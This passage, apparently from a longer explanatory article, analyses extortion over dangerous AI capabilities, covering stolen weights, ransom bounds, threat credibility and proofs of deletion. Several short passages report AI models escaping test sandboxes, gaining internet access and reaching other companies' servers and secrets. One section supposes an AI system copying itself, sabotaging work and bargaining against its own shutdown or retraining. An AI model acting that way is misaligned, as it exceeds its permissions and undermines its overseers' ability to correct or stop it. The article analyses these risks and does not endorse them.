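# Bargaining under threat over a dangerous AI capability

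## The parties, the thing held and the kinds of deal

Bargaining under threat over a dangerous AI capability is a form of coercion. One party, the threatening actor, holds such a capability, or could seize or destroy it, and demands something from the developer (the company or state project that built it). The demand may be for money, access, or a change in what the developer does. The term "threatening actor" applies whether or not the demand is lawful or fair, so it covers both a criminal who has a copied file and a ministry acting under a statute.

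The developer then has to guess whether the other side will carry out its threat if refused, and whether it will leave the developer alone if it gets what it asked for. Economists and political scientists have studied such problems since the 1950s, often with nuclear weapons, strikes and kidnappings in mind. Much of their work applies to AI. One complication is that the thing at stake is often a computer file, which a person can hand over while keeping a copy.

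### Dangerous capabilities and how someone can hold one

A capability is something an AI model can do, or can help a person do. It is dangerous when misuse could cause severe harm. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compiles a working list from developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list includes help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication (a model copying itself to other computers and running there unaided) and the automation of AI research. The policies set thresholds for these capabilities, and METR (2025) defined a threshold as the point at which a capability would pose severe risk and require new precautions.

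The ability to find software flaws is the easiest case to picture. A model that finds an unknown flaw can help the program's maker repair it or help an intruder get in. Anthropic limited early access to its Claude Mythos model to selected partners doing defensive security work, according to Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre. In one test, a researcher urged an early version to escape from a sealed computer and send a message. It escaped and also devised a multi-step attack that gave it broad internet access, according to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*.

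A developer can't simply remove such abilities. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that many of the abilities that make a model valuable also make it dangerous. So the developer wants to keep the capability and prevent others from getting it, which gives a threatening actor leverage.

The fullest way to hold a capability is to have the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. RAND (2024), an American research institute, explains that a stolen copy is valuable partly because running a model takes far fewer resources than building one. Building a leading model takes data, research and a great deal of computing power; reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen copy, the holder needs computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand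 tokens (about 750 words), and the model's architecture, the layout of its parts, which a skilled holder might infer from the weights. The developer's monitoring and account bans don't affect a copy on someone else's machines, and no one can recall a copy once it has leaked. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Source code, the programs used to train and run a model, gives its holder less leverage than the weights do. Someone who has the code but not the weights still needs the data and chips to train a working model. But the code is harder to guard. Many employees need to know a model's design, and RAND notes that an engineer can memorize the architecture, whereas the weights of a leading model fill terabytes and are easier to monitor.

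A third form is account access, the ability to use a model that still runs on machines the developer or its partners control. In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online chat gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor's systems. Account access is of little use for extortion because the developer can cut it off as soon as it finds out.

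A user can make account access last by training another model on the first one's answers, which is called distillation. This produces a partial copy that no one can revoke. Senior US officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling Claude and ChatGPT. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* cautions that nobody outside knows how much of the ability of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, came from distillation.

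The last form is legal power over the developer, which doesn't require holding anything. The Frontier Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the same issue of Transformer. Even an unused power can influence a developer, and the result can work like a bargain whether or not either side calls it one. Business Standard reported that the US government considered limiting foreign access to two of Anthropic's models but held off after the company added safeguards.

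### Who makes the demand

A **thief** comes from outside and usually wants money. He can threaten to publish what he took, sell it to a rival or a criminal, or use it himself. In May 2026, a group calling itself TeamPCP advertised source code from the French developer Mistral for about $25,000, a price it called negotiable, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Thieves also target the companies that serve AI developers and their customers. A financially motivated group took billing records and access credentials from one such company, Fireworks, which lost AI-related datasets in a second breach the same month (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

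A foreign intelligence service may also steal weights, and Wasil and colleagues base one of their three emergency scenarios on a theft by a foreign actor. But a thief who wants the capability for itself has little reason to contact the developer, because secrecy is probably worth more to the thief than a ransom. Theft therefore leads to extortion only when the thief values the developer's money or obedience more than using the capability in secret.

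An **insider** is an employee or contractor whose job already gives them access. Insiders can leak, delete or sabotage, and they know which files matter. Their motives are more mixed than a thief's. Some want money, while others may think the developer is doing something reckless. In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, worried employees believe their company's new system endangers national security and don't know whom to tell. Such a person might demand that the company halt a training run, and money would not settle that demand.

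A **government** makes its threats openly, through orders, blacklists and the loss of contracts. It may want the capability for its own forces, or want the developer to withhold it from others. Courts have ruled both ways in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that a judge struck down one "supply-chain risk" label in August 2026. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld a separate one in September. Anthropic could challenge the government in court, an option that is of little use against an anonymous thief.

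An **AI system** differs from the other parties because it is also the thing they try to get hold of. A model acting against its developer's wishes might copy itself elsewhere, sabotage its work or threaten to release secrets, and might demand that the developer not shut it down or retrain it. The loss-of-control scenario from Wasil and colleagues includes a system that can resist shutdown and perhaps copy itself to a remote data centre.

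An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 is good evidence that an AI system can seize things of value, but it doesn't show how one would bargain. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and also reached hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. By OpenAI's account, the models were looking for information they could use in the evaluation. They took it and made no demands of anyone.

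### Threat, promise and the kidnapper's problem

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling treated most conflicts as bargaining, since each side's result depends on what the other chooses and some outcomes are worse for both. The strategist Daniel Ellsberg, in a 1959 lecture that RAND printed as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), reduced bargaining under threat to four outcomes, which depend on whether the victim resists or complies and whether the threatener punishes or not. Carrying out a threat normally leaves the threatener worse off, so threats are inherently somewhat implausible. A threat is credible if the other side expects the threatener to carry it out after a refusal.

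A demand needs an assurance as well as that kind of credibility. As the political scientist Reid Pauly put it to the Belfer Center at Harvard, a person who shouts "Stop or I'll shoot" also implies that he won't shoot if the other stops. Schelling made the point about nuclear weapons: a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it comes with an implicit promise to spare him if he complies. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro treat threats and assurances as equally important and argue that scholars have neglected assurances. A developer won't pay to keep its weights offline if it expects them to be published anyway.

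Assurances are hard to give because of what theorists call a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a deal to a fight, but one of them will later gain by breaking the deal and cannot bind itself now. The other side expects this, so the deal fails. Schelling illustrated the problem with a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to let his captive go. The captive gladly promises not to inform on him, but both know that the captive will have nothing to lose by talking to the police once he is free. Even if the captive is sincere, the kidnapper cannot rely on his promise, so the captive stays locked up or is killed.

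Schelling's solution is for the captive to give the kidnapper material for blackmail. He can confess to something he has done or, if he has nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then believe the captive's promise of silence, because he could reveal the secret if the captive talked. A credible promise is one that the other side expects the promiser to keep after it has paid or yielded. Such a promise needs a penalty for breaking it. In ordinary business the courts provide the penalty, so Schelling counted the "right" to be sued as a privilege that lets a company make promises others will rely on. An extortionist has no such privilege. When a thief steals a model's weights and promises silence, the developer has to ask what would make him keep that promise.

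In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) classes coercive assurance as a commitment problem and argues that even severe and believable threats can fail without it. In a later book, *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) adds that whatever makes the threat more believable tends to make the assurance less so. For example, if a thief has already lined up buyers, his threat to sell is easy to believe, but his promise to turn them away is hard to believe. Pauly's cases are states under pressure to give up nuclear programmes, among them Libya and Iran. He notes that strong states have succeeded in only about a third of their attempts at coercion of any kind. That rate is weak evidence about criminals, who want different things and can hide who they are, but the tension between threat and assurance doesn't depend on the parties being states.

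### Three kinds of deal

How much trust a deal requires depends on what changes hands.

**Return of a unique object.** A hostage, a painting or a canister of stolen uranium can be in only one place. Economists call such a thing a rival good, meaning that if one party has it, the other doesn't. Getting it back ends that threat, since the thief can't make a second demand over an object he no longer has. The danger lies in the exchange, when one side has to go first. Deals over AI seldom take this form. The nearest case would be an attacker who had destroyed or locked the developer's own copies of a model and offered to restore them. Even then, the developer would regain the use of its model but would not learn whether the attacker had kept a copy.

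**A promise not to use or publish a copy.** Weights and source code are non-rival goods, which means that someone can hand them over and still keep a copy. The developer usually has its own copy and needs nothing returned. It pays the other party not to use or publish theirs, and there is no date after which it can be sure they won't. *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026), from the Russian technology outlet CNews, reports that TeamPCP offered to delete Mistral's code in exchange for payment. Amir's *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (2026) reports that similar-looking code was on sale again four months later. A deletion promise is a promise to destroy stolen files, and a repeat demand is a further demand over the same files after a first payment.

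In some deals, the threatening actor wants **a change in the developer's conduct**, such as opening a model to the military, halting a training run or leaving an AI system running. The developer then makes a promise too, and may have to keep it for years. If an insider gives up his stolen files in return for a halt to training, he loses his leverage, and the developer could quietly start again. If he keeps the files as security, the developer remains under threat. Some concessions also change the balance of power between the parties, as when a developer gives up the capability that made others treat it carefully.

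### A running example

The theory is easier to follow with one case and one set of numbers. A thief has copied the weights of a developer's model. The developer still has its own copy, and its business runs as before. If the thief releases the weights, the developer loses $100 million. The thief offers to delete his copy for a payment, P. Ellsberg's four outcomes then look like this from the developer's side:

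| | Thief keeps quiet | Thief releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer refuses | loses nothing | loses $100 million |
| Developer pays | loses P | loses P + $100 million |

In either column, paying leaves the developer worse off by P, so it makes sense only if it changes what the thief does next. A developer certain that refusal would lead to release and payment to silence would pay up to $100 million. Doubt on either point lowers the most it would pay.

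The $100 million is an invented round number for what the developer would lose if the thief released the model, which is future income as customers turn to the free copy, plus the cost of lawsuits and new security. It is of the same order as the training costs that RAND cites but doesn't include them, because that money is gone whatever the thief does. The figure also leaves out harm to everyone else. If the model can help someone make a biological weapon, most of the damage from a release would fall on people who have no part in the negotiation, and a developer counting only its own losses has no reason to bargain on their behalf.

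## Theory: how a ransom is priced and when a threat is believed

### The most a developer should pay

The developer in the running example doesn't know what the thief will do, so it has to compare two risks. Let p be the probability that he releases the weights after a refusal, and q the probability that he releases them after a payment. D is what a release would cost the developer, $100 million. R is the ransom, which the table above called P. Refusing costs the developer pD on average, and paying costs R + qD. Paying is worthwhile only if it costs no more than refusing, which means

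R ≤ (p − q)D

Suppose p is 0.6 and q is 0.4. Refusal then costs $60 million on average, while payment costs $40 million plus the ransom, so the developer should pay at most $20 million.

Suppose there are ten thieves. Four would publish whatever the developer did, four would never publish, and two would publish only if refused. A payment changes the outcome only with those two, so it is worth two tenths of $100 million, or $20 million. Estimating q for a copied file is hard, so the next section covers it separately.

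The bound assumes that the developer cares only about average losses. A company that would go bankrupt from a $100 million loss might sensibly pay more than $20 million for the same cut in risk. R need not be a cash payment. If the thief demands a halt to training that would cost $30 million in lost sales, the developer should refuse that too.

Suppose a release would also do $1,000 million of damage to the public, on top of the developer's $100 million loss. A government that counts all the losses would put D at $1,100 million and its bound at $220 million. If the thief asks for $50 million, the developer should refuse, but the government would want the developer to pay, even if both agree exactly on p and q. The thief can exploit this difference by taking his demand to the government, which has reason to pay up to eleven times as much as the developer.

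However, in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, a study of malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017) point out that every refusal makes the crime less profitable and so protects the people whom the criminals would attack next. A government should therefore subtract from its bound the cost of the future attacks that a payment encourages. If that cost exceeded $200 million in the example, the government's bound would fall below the developer's, and the government might forbid a payment that the developer wanted to make.

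### How sure the target has to be

In his 1959 lectures, Ellsberg took the demand as given and asked how likely punishment must look before the target gives in. He called this threshold the critical risk. If the developer trusts the thief to keep quiet once paid, the critical risk is R/D, so a $20 million demand works once the developer thinks release is more than 20% likely if it refuses. If the developer sees a 40% chance of release even after payment (q = 0.4), the critical risk rises to q + R/D, or 60%.

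For any demand above $60 million, that sum exceeds 100%. This developer wouldn't pay $61 million even to a thief who was certain to publish after a refusal, because it trusts him too little. The example puts numbers on Pauly's argument about assurances.

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Ellsberg applied the idea of critical risk to nuclear war by asking how likely an American attack would have to look before Soviet leaders preferred to strike first. If American missiles were easy to destroy on the ground, striking first would be far better than being struck, so the critical risk would be low and an ambiguous radar signal might be enough to start a war. An extortionist wants to lower the critical risk, but Ellsberg wanted to raise it, for instance by putting missiles on submarines.

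Ellsberg later used the same idea to explain why American threats worked in Cuba in 1962 and failed in Vietnam. In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (1970), he argued that the coercer must get the risk the target perceives above its critical risk, by raising the first or lowering the second. Soviet leaders could take their missiles home without endangering their regime, and the United States could quickly have destroyed the missiles if they hadn't. North Vietnam would have had to give up far more. Its critical risk was much higher, the risk it perceived was much lower, and the United States could do little about either. Ellsberg had taken part in both decisions, but he was explaining two outcomes he already knew.

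The simplest way to lower the critical risk is to demand less. Cutting the demand from $20 million to $5 million lowers the risk from 60% to 45%. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes the same choice for states, which gain more from a larger demand if it succeeds but face a greater risk of war.

A threat can also work when the target doubts it, provided that the target would lose little by complying and the punishment would be terrible. Slate (2013) retells a hold-up from December 1958, in which an old woman put a glass of colourless liquid on a bank counter, gave the teller a note saying it was acid, and threatened to splash the teller unless she got what she wanted. The teller could satisfy her with the bank's money, so even a small chance that the liquid was acid was reason enough to comply.

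A large demand requires a more believable threat. RAND's summary of Ellsberg's lecture lists four ways to make a threat more believable: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing (or being) irrational. A thief might bind himself by setting up a program that publishes the weights on a fixed date unless the money arrives. For a forfeit, he could announce the deadline under a name he uses with other victims, who would no longer fear him if he backed down. Game theorists have since refined the idea of critical risk, and *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* puts it into a model of a nuclear crisis in which the sides bargain step by step with incomplete information.

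### A kidnapper who gains nothing by killing

The bound (p − q)D assumes that the victim can only accept or refuse the demand. Real victims often reply with a smaller offer. The economist Reinhard Selten included such counteroffers in *A simple game model of kidnapping* (1976), which Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017) restate and extend in *Kidnapping model*.

The kidnapper demands a ransom, R. The family offers an amount C between zero and R. The kidnapper then either takes the money and frees the hostage, or kills the hostage. If he kills the hostage, he gets no money and, if the police catch him, faces a punishment at least as severe as if he had freed the hostage. A calculating kidnapper therefore always frees the hostage, so a family that was sure he was calculating would offer nothing.

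Selten therefore added a chance that the kidnapper kills irrationally because the offer insults him. He set that chance at a(1 − C/R), where a is the chance that the kidnapper kills if the family offers nothing. An offer of half the demand halves the danger, and payment in full removes it. Suppose a is 0.6, the family's loss from a killing is equivalent to $100 million, and the police never catch anyone. The family's best replies are then as follows:

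| Demand | Family's best offer | Chance of a killing | Kidnapper's average takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $37.5 million | $37.5 million | 0% | $37.5 million |
| $60 million | $30 million | 30% | $21 million |
| $100 million | $16.7 million | 50% | $8.3 million |
| $150 million | nothing | 60% | nothing |

The kidnapper's best demand is the highest one the family will meet in full, which is a/(1 + a) times the family's loss, or $37.5 million here. If he asks for more, the family offers less and he is more likely to end up with nothing. A family that could only pay in full or refuse would pay up to $60 million, so being able to make a counteroffer lowers the most it will pay in full by $22.5 million.

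The same reasoning applies to the stolen weights. Suppose a thief who is offered nothing publishes in anger one time in three, and the rest of the time still lets the file out with 40% probability, the same as after a payment. The overall probability of release is then 0.6, the value of p used earlier. Under Selten's method, the thief's best demand is $15 million, compared with $20 million if the developer can only accept or refuse.

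Selten also found that better policing can raise the ransom demand. If the police catch the kidnapper after a ransom is paid, the family gets its money back, so a higher chance of capture makes the family willing to pay more. With a 50% chance of capture, the best demand in the example doubles to $75 million. More policing can still deter the crime, because the kidnapper faces punishment more often. Iqbal and colleagues avoid increasing what the family will pay by raising the chance of capture only for kidnappers who kill. They also warn that if the police were better at catching those who had released their hostages, killing might become rational. An arrest helps less with weights, because the police may recover the ransom but cannot be sure of finding every copy.

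### Ultimatums and haggling

If the sides can go on exchanging offers, the result depends on which of them can better afford to wait. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues apply the standard model of alternating offers, in which each side has a discount factor, a number that measures how much it loses by delay. A factor of 0.9 per week means that $1 next week is worth 90 cents today. If t is the thief's factor and v the victim's, and handling the money costs the thief nothing, his opening demand should be this fraction of the most the victim would pay:

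(1 − v) / (1 − tv)

The victim should accept at once, because waiting would not improve the terms. With the developer's limit of $20 million, the price is $18.3 million if the thief's discount factor is 0.99 and the developer's is 0.9. The price is $10.5 million if both factors are 0.9, and $1.8 million if the thief's is 0.9 and the developer's is 0.99.

Hernandez-Castro and colleagues expect the criminals to be more patient, since they have other victims to attend to while a business locked out of its files loses money every day. But a developer facing a threat to publish its stolen weights loses little by waiting, and in a few months it may have a better model that makes the stolen one less valuable. Meanwhile, the thief risks arrest. In this respect the developer is in a stronger position than a hospital that can't open its patient records, so the thief would probably set a deadline.

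An ultimatum removes the advantage of patience. If the thief makes a final offer and the developer believes it is final, the thief can ask for almost the full $20 million. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues suggest asking for slightly less than the maximum, because people in experiments often reject offers that seem unfair, even at a cost to themselves.

But an ultimatum is itself a threat, and after a refusal the thief would rather take $10 million than nothing. A developer who expects him to come back with a lower price will wait for it. Under what economists call the Coase conjecture, a seller whom buyers expect to cut prices loses most of his bargaining power. Criminals can avoid this by building a reputation for never giving way, but only if there are always more victims to come. If everyone knew which victim would be last, the criminals would have no reason to stay tough with him, so they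 would have none with the victim before him, and so on back to the first.

Criminals have often lowered their ransom demands when victims objected. In a test cited by Hernandez-Castro and colleagues, an employee of the security company F-Secure told the operators of four kinds of ransomware that the price was too high. Three of them cut it, by 17% to 67%. The operators of Cerber refused, and Hernandez-Castro and colleagues predicted that others would eventually do the same. That doesn't seem to have happened where the sums are large. Ryan, Fokker and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation*, report that criminals who attack big organisations are typically willing to lower their demands. Someone who steals the weights of a leading model has even less reason to build a reputation for refusing to negotiate, unless he also extorts other companies.

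### Pricing without knowing the victim's limit

So far the thief has known the most his victim would pay. Ransomware gangs usually don't know this, and in a 2017 paper Hernandez-Castro and colleagues study what they should charge.

A gang that can't tell its victims apart has to charge them all the same price. Suppose 40% of victims pay a ransom of $300 and each payment costs the gang $10 to handle. The gang earns an average of $116 per victim. If it raises the price to $350 and only 30% pay, the average falls to $102, so the increase was a mistake. If 35% still pay, the average rises to $119, and the gang should raise the price further. By experimenting, a gang can find its best price without knowing anything about individual victims.

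The most profitable ransom is often one that most victims refuse. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues surveyed 149 people at a University of Kent open event about what their computer files were worth to them. They calculated that the most profitable ransom was about £950, which only around one victim in ten would pay. It would bring in an average of £99 per victim, compared with about £60 from a ransom of £150 that more than 40% would pay. The respondents were 24 years old on average and were pricing an imaginary loss, so the figures are weak evidence about companies. But the reasoning holds for any group of victims in which a few would pay far more than the rest, so a high refusal rate doesn't show that extortion is failing.

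A gang earns still more if it can charge each victim a different price, which economists call price discrimination, because it can ask more of those who would pay more without losing the others. The operators of one strain, Shade, spied on their victims' finances to decide what to ask. This was slow and made them easier for investigators to trace, but it is more worthwhile when the victim is a company that might pay millions. Ryan and colleagues note that attackers read a target's shareholder reports and then search its network for business plans and current accounts. A thief who has got far enough into an AI developer's systems to copy its weights may well have found the developer's own estimate of what a leak would cost.

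Even then he can be wrong, and Ryan and colleagues show how much depends on his mistakes. They adapt Selten's model to an attacker who has locked a large organisation's data. He estimates what the data are worth and makes a demand, the victim makes one counteroffer, and he either accepts it or walks away. His best demand is

aβx / (1 + a)

where x is the value of the data to the victim, β is the chance that the unlocking key works, and a is his aggressiveness. In this model a can be much larger than 1. Since the attacker always walks away from an offer of nothing, βx is the same thing as (p − q)D with p equal to 1. If β is 0.6 and x is $100 million, the victim would pay up to $60 million for the key. An attacker with the aggressiveness that Ryan and colleagues find most profitable, 4.68, should ask for about $49 million.

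If the attacker knew x exactly, he would ask for what the victim was willing to pay, and the victim would pay at once. Greater aggressiveness would then always earn him more. When he has to guess, he sometimes asks for too much, the victim offers less, and he may walk away. At an aggressiveness of 4.68, an offer of 90% of the demand has a 39% chance of ending the talks, and an offer of half has a 96% chance. Doubling the aggressiveness lowers his average profit by about 7%, because he loses too many ransoms when he guesses wrong.

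These figures come from a rule about anger that was chosen, not measured in real negotiations. The researchers justify making their attacker harsher than Selten's kidnapper by noting that a criminal who withholds a key doesn't have to kill anyone. A weights thief falls somewhere between the two, because he has to act to publish the weights, which takes only a few clicks but may cost him money.

Fang, Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Should the Ransomware be Paid?*, model a victim who can't tell whether a hacker is genuine and will unlock the files for money, or a fake who will take the money and do nothing. The victim knows only the odds. They find that fakes may be more common than one would expect, because posing as an extortionist can be profitable. Fakes make victims warier of paying anyone, which reduces what genuine extortionists earn.

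### When a thief gains by publishing

After a refusal, the thief still has a file that he might sell. If he publishes it, anyone can have it for free and no one will buy it. A thief who cares only about the money from this one file should therefore never publish it. A developer sure of that would put p close to zero and offer almost nothing. Ellsberg found the same implausibility in threats generally, so the developer has to consider what else the thief might gain by publishing.

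Publishing the weights may earn the thief a reputation that helps him with later victims. Suppose that publishing one developer's weights makes the next victim think release is 70% likely after a refusal, up from 60%. If that victim also stands to lose $100 million, its bound rises by $10 million. That increase could easily justify giving up the sale of a file with few buyers; TeamPCP was asking only about $25,000 for Mistral's code. But this requires that there be a next victim and that it know it is dealing with the same thief. A gang that extorts companies of every kind meets both conditions more easily than someone who has committed a single theft.

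A person may carry out a threat out of spite or conviction rather than for profit. A sacked employee may want to hurt the company even if he suffers for it. If an insider thinks the model is dangerous, his threat to publish internal documents about the danger is easier to believe than a threat to publish the weights, which would bring about what he fears.

The thief can also threaten to sell to a rival instead of publishing. This threat is believable even if he isn't angry and has no reputation for carrying out threats, because the sale would make him money. Economists have studied a similar case, an inventor with an unpatented idea. He has to explain the idea to a company to interest it, and the company could then use it without paying him. But he could also explain it to a competitor, and the company may pay him not to.

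A developer has most reason to pay a thief not to sell its model to a rival when competition would destroy most of the profit. Suppose the developer earns $100 million while nobody else has the model, and that it and the rival would earn $30 million each if both had it. The rival would pay the thief up to $30 million. The developer would lose $70 million from the sale, so it can outbid the rival, and any price between $30 million and $70 million suits both the developer and the thief. If the developer and the rival would earn $60 million each instead, the developer would lose only $40 million and the rival could outbid it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, and the two are hard to tell apart in a case like this.

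The comparison with the inventor is imperfect in two ways. An inventor can sell his idea openly, but a company that buys stolen weights risks prosecution and would struggle to explain where its new model came from. That lowers what most rivals would bid, though perhaps not what a foreign government would. The $70 million also assumes that the thief, once paid, turns the rival away. If q is 0.4 and the thief is certain to sell unless paid, the developer's limit falls to $42 million.

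The thief first has to show that he has the file. Suppose the developer thinks there is an even chance that he is bluffing. That halves both p and q, and the most it should pay drops from $20 million to $10 million. Proof is therefore worth up to $10 million to him, but providing it also gives the developer information about the theft. The developer can ask for a few thousand numbers from places in the file that it chooses, then compare them with its own copy. If they match, it also learns which version he took. That narrows down when the theft happened and which machines and employees had access, so the developer can fix the security flaw and may be able to identify him.

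A rival buyer is harder to convince because it has no original to compare with the thief's copy. The thief could let the buyer question the model, but he might be forwarding the questions to the developer's paid service and sending back the answers. If he hands over the weights for inspection, the buyer already has them and no longer needs to pay.

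## Theory: why a promise to delete a copy is hard to believe

A thief can prove that he has a model's weights by reading out a few thousand of the numbers, but he has no comparable way to prove that he has deleted them. The most the developer should pay is (p − q)D, where q is the chance of a release after payment, so doubt about deletion lowers the limit. In the running example, q is 0.4 and the limit is $20 million. If the developer could be certain of deletion, q would be zero and the limit would be $60 million. A thief who intends to delete his copy would therefore earn much more if he could prove it.

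The probability of a release after payment, q, is the chance that the thief keeps a copy multiplied by the chance that a kept copy gets out. If the developer puts these at 80% and 50%, q is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Technical evidence of deletion affects the first estimate. The second depends mostly on what the thief would gain by using the copy, though a copy can also get out against his wishes if a partner sells it or another criminal steals it.

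### Proving that a device is empty

Extortionists do offer evidence. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) reproduces messages that gangs sent to their victims. One gang promised to send a log of the wiping after payment, and another said it would destroy the server that held the files. Both may have meant it, but a log only records what happened to one copy, and the gang could have made another earlier.

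Computer scientists have a more rigorous test, called a proof of secure erasure, in which a computer called the verifier checks that another device has overwritten its memory. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, credit the first such protocol to Perito and Tsudik. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, then requests randomly chosen blocks of it. The device can answer reliably only if it has stored the random data, which leaves no room for anything else. A device that held back 1% of its memory would fail about one request in a hundred, so 500 requests would catch it more than 99% of the time.

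The device can cheat by passing the questions to a second computer that holds the random data, which lets it keep its old contents and still answer. Most protocols therefore require the verifier to isolate the device during the test, for example in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Bursuc and colleagues instead have the verifier measure how quickly each answer comes back, since answers from a distant helper would arrive too late. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares protocols by whether they need isolation and how much of the memory they erase. Bursuc and colleagues note that the security proof for one earlier design covers only 1/32 of the device's memory.

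Even a perfect test of this kind covers only one device, which the verifier has to be able to identify, for instance by looking at it. The designers meant it for people clearing malicious software off their own small devices, who know which devices those are. A developer doesn't know how many discs a thief has used. The thief could pass the test on a server and still have the weights on a hidden disc.

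### Certified deletion

In *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, Broadbent and Islam (2019) use a locked safe to explain the problem. If Alice gives Bob a locked safe and he returns it without having had the key, she knows that he can't read the papers inside, even if he gets the key later. But Bob can copy an encrypted file before he returns it, and the key will also open the copy.

In general, nobody can copy a quantum state, and Broadbent and Islam use this to make a file behave like the safe. Alice scrambles her message with random bits and stores those bits in qubits, the quantum counterparts of ordinary bits. She prepares each qubit in one of two ways and keeps her choices secret. Anyone who reads a qubit the wrong way gets a random result and destroys the bit it held.

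To delete the message, Bob reads every qubit in the second way and sends Alice the results. She checks them against the qubits she prepared in the second way. If they match, he has almost certainly destroyed the contents of the other qubits, which he needed to unscramble the message. The message then stays unreadable even if he later learns the key.

The guarantee holds only if Bob gets the key after he has deleted the qubits. If he had both at once, he could read the message and still produce a convincing proof of deletion. The guarantee also covers only data that the owner encoded in this way before handing it over. Weights stolen from an ordinary computer are ordinary data, so no later procedure can show that the thief has no copies.

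A developer that planned ahead would still struggle to use the scheme, because it needs more qubits than the message has bits, and a terabyte is eight trillion bits. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) later extended the idea to public-key encryption and to communication over ordinary channels. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) described schemes for homomorphic encryption, which allows someone to compute on data without decrypting it. In principle, a customer might one day run a model without seeing its weights and then prove that the encrypted copy was gone. That would protect the developer from a dishonest customer, but not from someone who took the weights off the developer's own machines.

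### Paying a thief to wait

If a copy survives, the thief can make another demand. In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) model a threatener who can't commit to carrying out his threat if the victim refuses, or to holding back if the victim pays.

If carrying out the threat would cost him something, he gets nothing, like the thief who can only publish and gains nothing by it.

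In the earlier example, a thief can sell to a rival for $30 million, which would cost the developer $70 million. If both sides know the last date on which the developer could pay, no deal is possible. On that date the thief would take any payment and then sell, since no more money is coming, so the developer won't pay. A year earlier, the thief knows that no later payment is coming, so he would sell then even if paid, and the developer won't pay then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier date, so the thief sells on the first day, although both sides would have preferred a deal.

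Regular payments can hold off the sale as long as there is no known last payment date. *Schelling on bargaining* (2005), a set of lecture slides, works through a model of the same form. The yearly payment can be anywhere between (1 − δ)b and (1 − δ)v, where b is what the threatener gains by acting, v is what the victim loses, and δ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the developer pays between $3 million and $7 million a year. The thief waits because he expects more money, and the developer keeps paying because it expects him to sell if it stops.

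The lower figure is slightly too low if the thief can take the year's payment and then sell anyway. Once he has the money, he will refrain from selling only if future payments are worth at least $30 million to him today, which requires about $3.3 million a year. Leppämäki (2025), in *Money Or Reputation*, models a blackmailer who can always return, and calls this kind of extra payment a blackmail premium. It compensates him for not taking the money and revealing the secret anyway. On this model, the developer must keep paying for the thief's silence for as long as the file is worth selling.

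Stolen weights fit the model imperfectly. Shavell and Spier assume that the threatener can carry out his threat only once, but a thief who has sold to one rival can approach another. The weights also lose value as better AI models appear. Suppose there is only a 40% chance that anyone will still want them next year. Future payments are then worth at most 0.9 × 0.4 × $70 million, or about $25 million, to the thief. He can get $30 million by selling today, so he sells. Monthly payments would ease this problem, because the weights lose little value between payments.

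The result about costly threats has an exception too. According to *A Theory of Brinkmanship Conflicts and Commitments*, a blackmailer can extract a stream of payments even when carrying out the threat would hurt both sides, if he can take visible steps that only risk that harm. A thief who would never publish the weights might be willing to store them carelessly for a day. If that creates a 1% chance of a leak, it costs the developer $1 million on average, and the thief can repeat it the next day.

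### What repeat demands do to the first payment

A stream of payments assumes that the thief always returns. More often the developer would have to guess. In the running example, suppose that each payment has a 50% chance of bringing another demand of the same size a year later, and that the developer would pay each time. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a payment of R commits it to an expected total of

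R × (1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + …) = R / (1 − 0.45) = 1.82R

The developer's limit of $20 million now has to cover the whole series. The first payment can be at most $20 million divided by 1.82, or $11 million. The limit is sensitive to the chance of a repeat:

| Chance that each payment brings another equal demand | Expected total as a multiple of the first payment | Most the developer should pay the first time |
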